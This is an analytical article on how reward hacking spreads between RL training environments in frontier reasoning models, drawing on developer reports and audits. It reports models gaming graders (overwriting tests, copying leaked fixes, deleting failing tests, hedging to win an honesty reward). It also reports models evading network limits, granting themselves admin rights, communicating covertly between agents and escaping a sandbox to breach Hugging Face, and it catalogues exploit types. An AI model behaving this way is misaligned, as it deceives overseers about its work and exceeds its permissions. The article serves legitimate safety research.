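# How reward hacking spreads between training environments in frontier reasoning models

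## How reasoning models are trained on many environments, and what a leaky one is

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before giving an answer or taking an action. Developers start with a model pretrained on a huge body of text, usually train it to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by rewriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass. Current models train on many tasks at once, and some of those tasks have flaws that let a model score well by cheating. It is important to know whether a model that learns to cheat on a few flawed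 tasks also cheats in the same way on tasks where that was never rewarded.

The method became widespread with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1-Zero. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek applied RL directly to its base model and used fixed rules to reward correct answers in the right format. It did not use a neural network as the grader because such a grader "may suffer from reward hacking" at scale, but fixed rules have turned out to be exploitable too.

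### Environments, graders and the training mix

An environment is a training task made up of a prompt, the tools the model may use, and a grader that scores the attempt. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the prompt asks the model to fix a bug in a code repository, the tools let it edit and run files, and the grader runs a test suite on the result. In another, the model has to build a pivot table in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares it with a reference solution. Graders vary a lot. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a cybersecurity grader that matches the type and location of a software crash against a stored report, while another model judges how websites look.

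An episode is one attempt at one task. It can be a single answer to an equation or a long stretch of reading files, running commands and correcting mistakes. Xiaomi's episodes average between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

Barber and Denain found that some people in the field use "environment" to mean a single task and others use it to mean a collection of tasks, so a count of environments depends on which meaning is used. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model on 147 environments in the second sense, which contain about 2.2 million tasks. Cheats often depend on the files and grader of one particular task, so most tasks in such an environment can be sound while the rest are broken.

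The training mix is the set of environments used in one RL run and the share of each. Xiaomi's mix is 68% coding, 13% aesthetic design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% context following. Each training step draws 1,568 prompts from the mix and runs 16 episodes on each, for a total of about 25,000 episodes, all used to update the same weights. Other developers also pool their environments. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RL stage that covers all available environments, from terminal use to mathematics to safety. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing diverse environments within each batch, partly to improve the model's performance in environments it wasn't trained on.

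Developers want what a model learns in one environment to carry over to others, and to some degree it does. Xiaomi trained its model with four harnesses (the programs that pass a model its prompts and carry out its tool calls) and tested it on three others that it hadn't used in training. The average coding score on those three rose from about 50% to 66%. However, the training algorithm strengthens whatever came before a high score, whether that was a skill or a trick.

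### Proxy reward and true reward

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that makes reward hacking easy to see. The model must combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 82, it could answer 3 × 25 + 7. The puzzle comes as two Python files, both of which the model may edit. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other holds the test that checks the answer.

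The grader gives a proxy reward of 1 if the test file returns True without an error, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. Khalifa and colleagues compute the true reward for measurement but do not use it in training. An episode contains reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The model can hack the reward by overwriting the test so that it always returns True, or by changing the target to 35 and writing 3 + 7 + 25. Each of these methods is an exploit. The hack rate is the fraction of episodes that contain reward hacking.

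*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build repository-repair environments. They find a bug report and its fix in a public project, restore the code to its state just before the fix, and grade the model with hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. They usually copy the project's entire history and then reset it. If they forget to remove the later history, the official fix remains in the environment and the model can look it up. Xiaomi also caught its model looking outside the copied project. When asked to repair an import bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, the model installed a newer release of pytest and read the source there.

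A patch copied in this way may be good code, and a check of the code alone would give it full true reward. But the task was to work out the repair from the bug report, and the model didn't do that. True reward has to measure whether the model did the task as intended, so in a case like this a person or another model has to read the episode and judge. Khalifa and colleagues chose their toy puzzle to avoid this difficulty.

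An environment is leaky if at least one exploit earns reward in it. It can be clean with respect to one exploit and still be leaky because of another. For example, removing a repository's later history stops the model from reading it there, but the environment may still be leaky if the model can reach the internet.

### Why impossible tasks reinforce cheating most

How much one successful cheat changes the model depends on how the other attempts at the same task scored. Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The trainer runs the model on the same prompt many times and gives each attempt a number, called its advantage, based on how it compares with the others. In the simplest version, which Xiaomi takes as its starting point, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward. Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely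 if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Xiaomi discards such groups, as do Zarov and colleagues and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, 2026).

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task with a pass-or-fail grader, where no honest attempt can pass and one passes by cheating. The mean reward is 1/16, so the cheat gets an advantage of 15/16 and each of the other attempts gets −1/16. If eight honest attempts had also passed, the mean would be 9/16, and the cheat and each honest success would get an advantage of 7/16.

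| Outcome of the 16 attempts | Advantage of a cheat | Advantage of an honest pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cheat passes, 15 attempts fail | 15/16 | – | −1/16 |
| 1 cheat and 8 honest attempts pass, 7 fail | 7/16 | 7/16 | −9/16 |
| 1 cheat and 15 honest attempts pass | 0 | 0 | – |
| 8 cheats pass, 8 attempts fail | 8/16 | – | −8/16 |
| 16 cheats pass | 0 | – | – |

The cheat's advantage is a little over twice as large on the impossible task, but its share of the positive weight probably matters more. It has all of that weight on the impossible task but only one ninth on the solvable task, where eight honest solutions receive the same advantage.

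*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for pass-or-fail rewards, the strength of a group's update depends on how much the attempts' results vary, and peaks when half of them pass. By that measure, the solvable task changes the weights more than the impossible one with its single cheat, though most of that change favours honest work. On the impossible task, results vary more as cheating spreads from one attempt to half of them. When eight of the 16 attempts cheat, their advantages add up to 4, compared with 15/16 for the lone cheat. The update approaches zero only as cheating becomes universal.

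The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which widens the gap. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) derives that, with this scaling, a lone success among n attempts gets an advantage of √(n − 1), or about 3.9 for 16 attempts. The cheat in a group with eight honest successes would get about 0.9.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a direct test of the effect of difficulty. The experiment trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems graded by judging models that sometimes accept a bad answer. Before training, the model solved problems in the hard pool 16.6% of the time and problems in the easy pool 76.1% of the time. Exploits took hold only on the hard problems, where an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. The result supports the direction of the argument,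 but it covers only one model and one subject, and it doesn't test the extreme case because even the hard problems had honest solutions.

Researchers sometimes deliberately build tasks that can be passed only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures cheating with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. Impossible tasks also end up in ordinary training mixes by accident. Zarov and colleagues found problems with an empty task statement in R2E-Gym, a public collection of coding environments. Buyers of environments try to screen such tasks out. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that no attempt passes may be infeasible. But a single successful cheat makes an impossible task look merely hard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security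 efforts* (2026) lists environments that are impossible to solve without cheating among the disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behaviour.

Catching the cheat is also less effective on these tasks. When Xiaomi's grader confirms that an episode relied on a leaked answer, it sets the reward to zero and recomputes the group. In the example with eight honest passes, the cheat's advantage drops from 7/16 to −8/16, so training discourages it. On the impossible task, all 16 attempts then score zero, so the group drops out and training neither rewards nor discourages the cheat.

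### Transfer, and three explanations for the same observation

An exploit transfers when it, or a variant of it, appears in an environment where it never earned reward. Anthropic reports something like this from training Claude Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, including on tasks whose prompts didn't mention one. Anthropic attributed this behavior to other environments whose prompts did include a reviewer.

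Attributions like this are hard to prove. If a developer trains a model on a mix that contains leaky environment A and later sees the model cheat in environment B, at least three different sequences of events could explain the cheating.

The most mundane explanation, and a serious possibility, is that the exploit was also rewarded in B and nobody noticed. In the audit by Zarov and colleagues, 60 of the 147 environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback text, stray metadata or error messages. A model that learned to look for answers there could have been rewarded for it in dozens of environments without any transfer. Environments can also leak after they are repaired. After the auditors removed the later history from a set of repository tasks called OpenSWE, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those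 sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. Someone who knew only about the repair would have considered OpenSWE clean and mistaken the cheating there for transfer.

To rule this out, researchers can run the exploit through B's grader and see how much reward it gets. Better still, they can keep B out of training, so that B cannot have reinforced the exploit. They still have to check how different B is from A, because an exploit that moves between two environments built from the same template has not spread far. Including a clean B in training is a harder test in one respect. A failed cheat there gets a negative advantage whenever honest attempts pass, so the model keeps cheating only if the gains from leaky environments outweigh those losses.

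The model may also have learned to cheat during pretraining or SFT. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with RL on their puzzle, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before RL, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to be cheats. The hack rate was still close to zero when RL began. Within a few hundred steps, two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, were cheating in 80% to 90% of episodes. Another, Llama3.1-8B, never started cheating.

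A low rate of cheating before RL does not show that the model learned to cheat during RL. If a model cheats in one attempt out of a hundred, a short test can miss it, but about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one cheat that the update can reinforce. The form of the exploit may hint at where it came from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the cheating examples, almost always overwrote the test file, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat in RL alone, always changed the target. Because these are different models, the contrast could have other causes.

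Comparing a model before and after RL on identical tasks gives better evidence of RL's effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with its RL-trained variant R1-Zero and finds substantially more cheating in R1-Zero. That counts against the idea that the model already cheated as much before RL. The comparison doesn't show which training environments were responsible, or whether any of them rewarded the same exploits that the benchmark tests for.

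In transfer proper, the model learns the exploit in A and carries it to B. The cleanest evidence would come from training two copies of one checkpoint on the same mix for the same number of steps, with the leak in A open for one copy and closed for the other. Researchers would then test both in a B that neither had trained on and whose grader does not reward the exploit. Because the copies differ only in the leak, any extra cheating by the first must come from it, apart from chance variation between runs, which calls for several runs of each. Training the second copy at full scale is expensive. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of its two MiMo models.

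Even this design does not completely separate a learned habit from an inherited one. A weak tendency to cheat from SFT could grow during training on A and only then appear in B. This would still be transfer, but of a tendency that began in SFT. Repeating the pair of runs from a checkpoint whose SFT data contain no cheating would show how much of the effect depends on that initial tendency.

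## What developers saw during their own training runs

Developers train on their full mixes of environments anyway, and the episodes from those runs show where each exploit turned up. Their accounts give the closest view of transfer at full scale, but none of those below includes results from a matching run with the leak closed.

### Notes to an absent reviewer

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks without one, and piling up disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, changed the environments to keep the model from learning these habits again, and resumed training. It described this in its post of 31 August 2026.

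The caveats are ordinary reward hacking. The model could earn the reward for honesty by hedging, so it hedged. Only the notes might be a case of transfer. Anthropic saw the model write notes to a reviewer on tasks that had none, and inferred that the habit came from tasks that did have one. The inference is reasonable because the habit is so specific. A model that had only learned to explain its code at length would have little reason to address the explanation to someone the prompt never mentioned. Still, programmers often write notes to reviewers, and the model will have read many of them in pretraining, so the habit could also have come from there.

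It is less clear whether the notes increased the reward on tasks without a reviewer. The prompts didn't mention one, but a judging model may still have scored the work, and a well-placed comment might have raised the score. In that case, the habit could have transferred from other tasks and then grown because it was rewarded, or it could have arisen independently. Scoring the same code with and without the notes would help settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

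Anthropic says it rolled back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour. If so, the model acquired the habit and carried it to other tasks within three days of training. SFT is therefore unlikely to have already instilled the habit at full strength, though SFT or pretraining could have left a faint tendency for RL to amplify. Anthropic doesn't say how many training steps those three days included or how quickly the notes spread.

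The restart also left Anthropic with two branches of training from one checkpoint, one with the original environments and one with the repaired ones. This was close to the paired experiment that would isolate transfer. If Anthropic had published how often the notes appeared in each branch on tasks without a reviewer, the comparison might be the best evidence of transfer from any frontier run. It would still be imperfect, because Anthropic fixed two problems at once and may also have changed some of the tasks to which the notes had spread.

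The post doesn't report how often the notes appeared in either branch, how many environments mentioned a reviewer, or what share of the mix those environments made up. Anthropic's description would fit notes that appeared in one episode in a thousand after training on a mix full of such environments, or in one in three after training on only a handful of them.

### Late detection hides the source

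Anthropic caught the notes early, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, it noticed the model's tendency to hack only late in training. Its brief retrospective doesn't name the environments that had rewarded the hacking. They may have been hard to identify by then, because an exploit first rewarded in one environment may later be rewarded in many, and developers can't tell from episodes at the end of a run which came first. Rolling back after late detection also discards much more training.

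Liu and Hu (2026), who reviewed 13 of Anthropic's model cards, date the start of the company's automated detection of reward hacking to 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later expanded this into automatic screening of every environment before and during each run. But by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

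When a developer calls an environment clean, it usually means that nobody has confirmed a problem there. This matters for any claim that a model cheated where cheating had never been rewarded. Many monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which is a weakness because training on that reasoning could teach a model to hide what it is really doing. Anthropic tries hard to avoid such training, but found that it had happened accidentally in a fraction of its runs.

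### How often Mythos Preview cheated during training

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) has some of the few public figures on cheating during a frontier training run. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand episodes from across the run. Tools built on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the episodes and scored each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers read some of the summaries and the episodes behind them.

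The most notable exploit was getting around network restrictions to download data that made the task easier. The model attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes, it gained more access to its execution environment than the task allowed. For example, it opened a command line from a restricted graphical interface, inserted commands into tool arguments, and recovered deliberately hidden information. Prompts forbidding such actions didn't always work. The model also deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying fault, but Anthropic doesn't give a rate for that.

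With Xiaomi's batch size of about 25,000 episodes per training step, even these low rates would produce about 12 attempts to get online at every step, and two or three successes.

An average over the whole training mix is weak evidence about transfer. A rate of 0.05% could mean that the model tried to get online in 5% of episodes in environments making up 1% of the mix, and never anywhere else. That would look like ordinary reward hacking in a few exploitable environments. The same rate could also come from occasional attempts across hundreds of environments, including many where going online never helped, which would need transfer or an inherited tendency to explain it. Anthropic doesn't break the rate down by environment, but it does report that the behaviour was rare even where it could have worked and been useful, so the model hadn't learned to do it routinely.

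Similar exploits recur in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, lists behaviours from training that Anthropic had also seen in earlier models. The model recovered reference solutions from version history and build caches, and it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Because of its assumptions about the grader, it sometimes gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. The list does not include how often each behaviour occurred.

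This could be one habit persisting from model to model, but the same exploitable environments may have stayed in the training mix, or each model may have found the exploits independently. Anthropic also trains on synthetic data generated by other models, which could pass on a habit before RL begins. OpenAI has traced one habit that seems to have spread partly in this way.

### Goblins, with and without the reward

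OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a personality setting called Nerdy. The reward meant to train that personality favoured answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

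The model learned to mention goblins because the grader rewarded it, though nobody had asked for that. Mentioning a goblin isn't cheating, but models learn exploits in the same way when a training environment has loopholes.

OpenAI then tracked the habit over training both with the Nerdy prompt, where the reward applied, and without it, a comparison missing from the account of the reviewer notes. As creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

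A habit can grow by a similar proportion in two conditions and still be far more common in one of them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the habit became ten times as common in both conditions, that ratio wouldn't change. The habit spread, but it remained far more common where it had been rewarded. Reporting only relative growth, or only whether the habit appeared elsewhere, would hide this difference.

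Another possible explanation is that some other reward also favoured goblins outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI compared outputs from the same tasks with and without the words, and the Nerdy reward stood out immediately, which makes a second source less likely but doesn't rule it out. A bigger complication is that models can inherit the habit through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which RL rewards the habit, the model's answers contain more of it, and some of those answers become SFT data. It found many examples with creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

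Both routes may well have operated. The parallel rise over training suggests transfer, and the SFT data could have passed the habit from one model to the next. A run without the Nerdy reward would have shown how much each route contributed, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

The habit of mentioning goblins probably spread more easily than most cheats would, because the two conditions differ in little more than the prompt that sets the personality. A stray mention also doesn't lower the model's reward on most tasks, whereas training in clean environments tends to discourage failed cheats.

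### A legitimate skill that becomes a cheat

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) analyzes a training run that contributed to the internal research model mainly responsible for the incident.

OpenAI trains some of its models to divide work among several agents, which communicate through a collaboration tool. In rare training episodes without that tool, agents found other ways to communicate, such as writing messages into web addresses on a shared page. OpenAI illustrates this with an invented message in which one agent gives the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as generalisation from multi-agent training.

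If that is right, the source environments may not have had exploits. They were meant to teach the model to work with other agents, which became cheating only when the model did it on tasks that each agent was supposed to solve alone. Developers could remove every exploit from the training environments and still get this kind of spread. The reviewer notes may be similar, since there is nothing obviously wrong with writing to a reviewer introduced in the prompt.

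However, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, training later reinforced the improvised communication, so the behaviour was earning reward on at least some of the tasks where it appeared. Over the run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This looks more like local rewards selecting the versions that worked best than a habit steadily spreading out of multi-agent training.

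The behavior could also plausibly have started by accident. Agents sometimes left notes in shared storage, often as reminders to themselves, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they weren't alone. A model with no multi-agent training might have arrived at the same behavior this way. OpenAI's explanation could still be correct, because a model used to collaborating would presumably notice the opportunity sooner, but the published evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

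Other cheating also increased during the run. OpenAI found that agents more often searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and probed the limits of their tools. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a flaw that let it write files to where the original was stored, gained access to the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time through an interface that had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full administrator rights and used them to change the time.

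Both agents earned reward for this, so ordinary reward hacking could account for the rise and neither case is evidence of transfer. A better candidate for transfer is the model's later behavior in cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI thinks the reinforcement may have made it more inclined to use similar techniques. But many of those tasks were so hard that no model had ever solved them, and that alone could lead a capable model to look for a workaround.

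Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this account of the training. METR and Redwood Research (2026), two organisations that study AI risk, sent three people to work at OpenAI for six days, but the earlier training incidents were outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI's figures come from monitors that it had improved with hindsight to catch the types of behaviour seen in the incident. This is a sensible way to find more cases, but it doesn't show which other habits spread unnoticed.

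### Attention to the grader can spread without an exploit

The possible transfers discussed so far involve particular habits. A model might instead learn a general tendency to focus on how its work is scored, and then find a cheat that works in each new environment. From the outside, this would look much like an exploit spreading.

OpenAI found that its model reasoned more about tests and grading as the RL run that produced o3 progressed. Researchers took checkpoints from the run, before any safety training, and gave them alignment evaluations, which are scenarios designed to reveal whether a model will deceive people or break rules. Over the run, the share of episodes in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run included no alignment environments, so an unnoticed reward in those environments can't explain the rise. Broader reasoning about grading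 and oversight also increased, in evaluations of both ability and alignment. The model also began to search its files for a grader that it assumed was there.

Over the same period, successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments. A strong focus on scoring can apparently develop without much successful cheating. Some of the cheating that developers blame on a few exploitable environments in the training mix might instead come from a tendency that RL encourages fairly generally.

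Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure that tendency. They distinguish it from a narrow trick, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, which a model can learn without ever reasoning about rewards. Their method starts with two copies of a checkpoint and trains each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second reads the opposite. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compute

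grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy).

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap. Because the two sets of documents are mirror images, any general tendency to use comprehensions cancels out.

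The gap tended to grow from early to late o3 checkpoints. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat. To check that the measure responds to reward hacking, they applied it to a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. So training a model to hack can increase its attention to the grader, and the o3 run suggests that this attention can also grow when successful hacking is rare.

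Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled RL episodes from Claude Opus 4.8 contained signs that the model was aware of a grader. In later work on a version of Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers studied coding environments using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. They divided the environments by how easily a model could exploit a judging model in them. Signs that the model was actively thinking about how to please or exploit the grader appeared almost exclusively in the high-risk group. Awareness of graders also rose during training mainly in that group, and it was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work.

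In the high-risk environments, the researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with grader awareness. The model became less likely to present minor choices as judgement calls, to draw attention to its own good conduct and to say that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. Rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use made the habits less common as well.

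These habits resemble the notes and caveats of Mythos Preview, but they seem to have stayed closer to the situations where they were rewarded. This is the best evidence from a developer against the view that whatever a model learns in an exploitable environment soon appears everywhere, though it isn't conclusive. The tool's descriptions can be unreliable, although a second method gave similar results, and the model Anthropic studied differed from the one it released. Perhaps the o3 and Mythos 5 findings are compatible because habits spread to situations that resemble the ones where they were useful. They might then appear more readily in an alignment evaluation, which looks like a test, than in response to a colleague's request, which usually doesn't.

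### Do defective environments do more than their share?

Anthropic says it has found empirically that environments open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, are "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour. Checking this requires knowing what share of the training mix was defective and what share of the bad behaviour came from it. The claim would hold if, for example, a tenth of the environments produced half of the cheating elsewhere. Anthropic reports flagging over 10% of its production mix during the April freeze, but the post includes no figure for the share of bad behaviour that came from defective environments.

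Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model took alarming measures to get a high score. It had not behaved as badly before this training. This is good evidence that training on hackable environments can cause such behaviour. But all 80 environments were hackable, so the experiment doesn't measure how much hackable environments contribute to the behaviour when they are a minority of an ordinary training mix.

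The claim is still plausible. Impossible tasks reinforce cheating so strongly that a few of them could have an outsized influence, and Anthropic's researchers have seen far more data than they have published. For now, though, outsiders have to take the word "disproportionately" on trust. Anthropic calls the connection to its security incidents of summer 2026 a hypothesis, and it doesn't believe that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment. Its claim is also about misaligned behaviour in general, which is broader than the spread of cheating.

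### What companies choose to disclose

Developers decide which of these cases to make public. The review of training behaviour in the April system card for Mythos Preview covers the attempts to get online in some detail, but doesn't mention the rollback or the notes to the reviewer, which came two months earlier. For the June card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to internal discussions and asked it to assess a draft of the alignment section. The model wrote that the draft was fair, but that it left out some problems Anthropic had found and fixed during development, and that competitive concerns limited the detail in a few places. Anthropic considered this review broadly reasonable, though a little generous.

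Some of this is reasonable, because a system card mainly describes the model that people will use, and a problem that a rollback removed may seem irrelevant to them. But such a problem is important to anyone studying transfer.

Conspicuous habits are also easier to catch. Goblins are funny, and a note to a nonexistent reviewer is strange enough to make someone investigate. If a model learned in one environment to look for answers in old files and then did so in 50 others, each case would look like a separate leak, and engineers might patch them one by one. Published cases could therefore understate how often exploits spread. They could also overstate it, because people have less reason to write about an exploit that stays where it began. For both reasons, the number of known cases doesn't show how common transfer is.

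The goblin case is the most convincing evidence that a rewarded habit can spread in a real training mix, because OpenAI measured it both where the reward applied and where it didn't. The reviewer notes are closer to actual cheating but come without numbers. Neither case shows how small a share of the mix can cause the spread. To show that, developers would have to publish the exploitable share of the mix alongside hack rates in clean environments, preferably for several runs, and none of these accounts gives those figures.

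## How much of a training mix is leaky

Several developers and auditors have published figures on cheating in training mixes, but they didn't all measure the same thing. Anthropic counted environments with flaws, while Xiaomi counted episodes in which its model cheated. The share of reward that came from cheating may be more useful for predicting what a model will learn. These three numbers can differ several-fold within a single run.

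### Environments, episodes and rewards

Suppose 10% of the environments in a mix are leaky and the trainer uses every environment equally often. The model cheats in 20% of its episodes in the leaky environments, and every cheat earns the reward. Half of all episodes earn the reward, counting both honest solutions and cheats. Cheating occurs in 10% × 20% = 2% of all episodes and 2% ÷ 50% = 4% of the rewarded ones. If the tasks were harder and only 10% of all episodes earned the reward, the same cheats would make up 20% of the rewarded episodes.

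The gap can be much wider in a single environment. In the OpenSWE audit by Zarov and colleagues, 36% of sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub, and those sessions collected about 87% of the reward. In SWE-rebench V2, another set of repository tasks, 11 of the 19 sessions with full reward had got their solution over the network. A model training on these tasks would have learned mostly from cheats.

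Where honest success is common, the share of episodes that exploit a leak is closer to the share of rewards earned that way. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding-tool company Cursor, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository repairs. The model found the published fix on the web in 57% of attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. These are test results for a released model, so they don't describe any training mix.

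They do show that the model didn't always need the cheats it was rewarded for. It scored 87.1%, with about 55 points coming from retrieved fixes. When Jain sealed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself. In training, the tasks behind the 14-point drop would probably matter most, because few of the rewarded solutions to them would be honest.

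Converting a share of environments into a share of episodes also requires knowing how often the trainer uses each environment. Zarov and colleagues draw an environment more often while the model's scores in it are changing quickly, and less often once they level off. This is a sensible use of compute, but a newly discovered exploit also makes scores change quickly. The schedule could therefore use a leaky environment more often just as the model is learning to cheat there, unless auditors notice first.

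### How many environments have exploits

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which flagged over 10% of its production mix during the April 2026 freeze. The reasons ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. A defect such as a grader that rejects correct answers doesn't reward cheating, so the leaky share could be well below 10%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flagged environments had exploits. If half did, the leaky share would be about 5%.

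The broken tasks still matter, because a task that can't be solved legitimately but can be exploited reinforces cheating especially strongly. Some of the flagged environments may have had both problems.

Anthropic probably also missed some leaky environments. Its reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings about some, and it acknowledges that its detection misses other flawed environments entirely. Anthropic was also screening the mix before April, so the 10% describes what was left after earlier filtering.

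Anthropic also rebuilt the process during the freeze. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, while other teams wrote a specification that every reward and environment had to meet. A repaired environment needed a new certification before Anthropic could use it in another run. After the freeze, Anthropic was still tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

Zarov and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a much larger share of their mix. They merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. Leaked reference answers were the most common exploit, but there were several others:

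| Exploit | Environments with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| Read the reference answer in feedback, metadata or errors | 60 |
| Give a constant or trivial answer that earns much of the score | 16 |
| Have an existing program do work that the model was supposed to write from scratch | 15 |
| Recover the solution from files, history or the network, or tamper with files the grader trusts | 14 |
| Collect reward for passive play or extra tool calls | 11 |
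| Store the expected outputs in a lookup table | 2 |

An environment can appear in several rows, so adding the rows doesn't give the number of leaky environments. Of the 147 environments in the mix, at least 41% were leaky if every leaked reference could earn reward. At most 78% were leaky, the share that received any fix, unless the audit missed some. Some leaks gave a model only limited help. SWE-rebench V2, for example, listed the names of hidden tests after each failed submission, which helps a model guess what the grader checks but doesn't supply a solution.

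Some cheats were simple. In one environment, the model had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The auditors found such cases by looking for clusters of identical scores. They also searched the episodes for suspicious commands and reconstructed the work behind the top three scores in each environment.

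This mix was not necessarily four times as leaky as Anthropic's. Each of the 60 environments is a collection of tasks, and perhaps only some of those tasks leaked. Zarov and colleagues also accumulated their fixes over a whole run, checking again every one to three days, while Anthropic reported what it flagged in one period. Their audit also includes openly available environments that other groups had built.

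Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation still on the repository's main branch in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks (19%) from Xiaomi's MiMo. This is surprising because Xiaomi had made an unusual effort to remove leaks from its training environments.

### Cleaning until the attacker gives up

In early experiments, Xiaomi's models tended to cheat on repository repairs by looking for fixes that other people had already published. *MiMo-V2.6* sorts these shortcuts into five patterns. In the first four, the model installed a newer release and read its source, downloaded single files from the project's public repository, cloned the whole current version, or read the bug's discussion and change history. On a task from the web framework Django, for instance, it opened the original bug ticket to find the change that had resolved it. In the fifth, the model only listed the available versions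 to see which might contain the fix, which Xiaomi treats as a step towards copying it.

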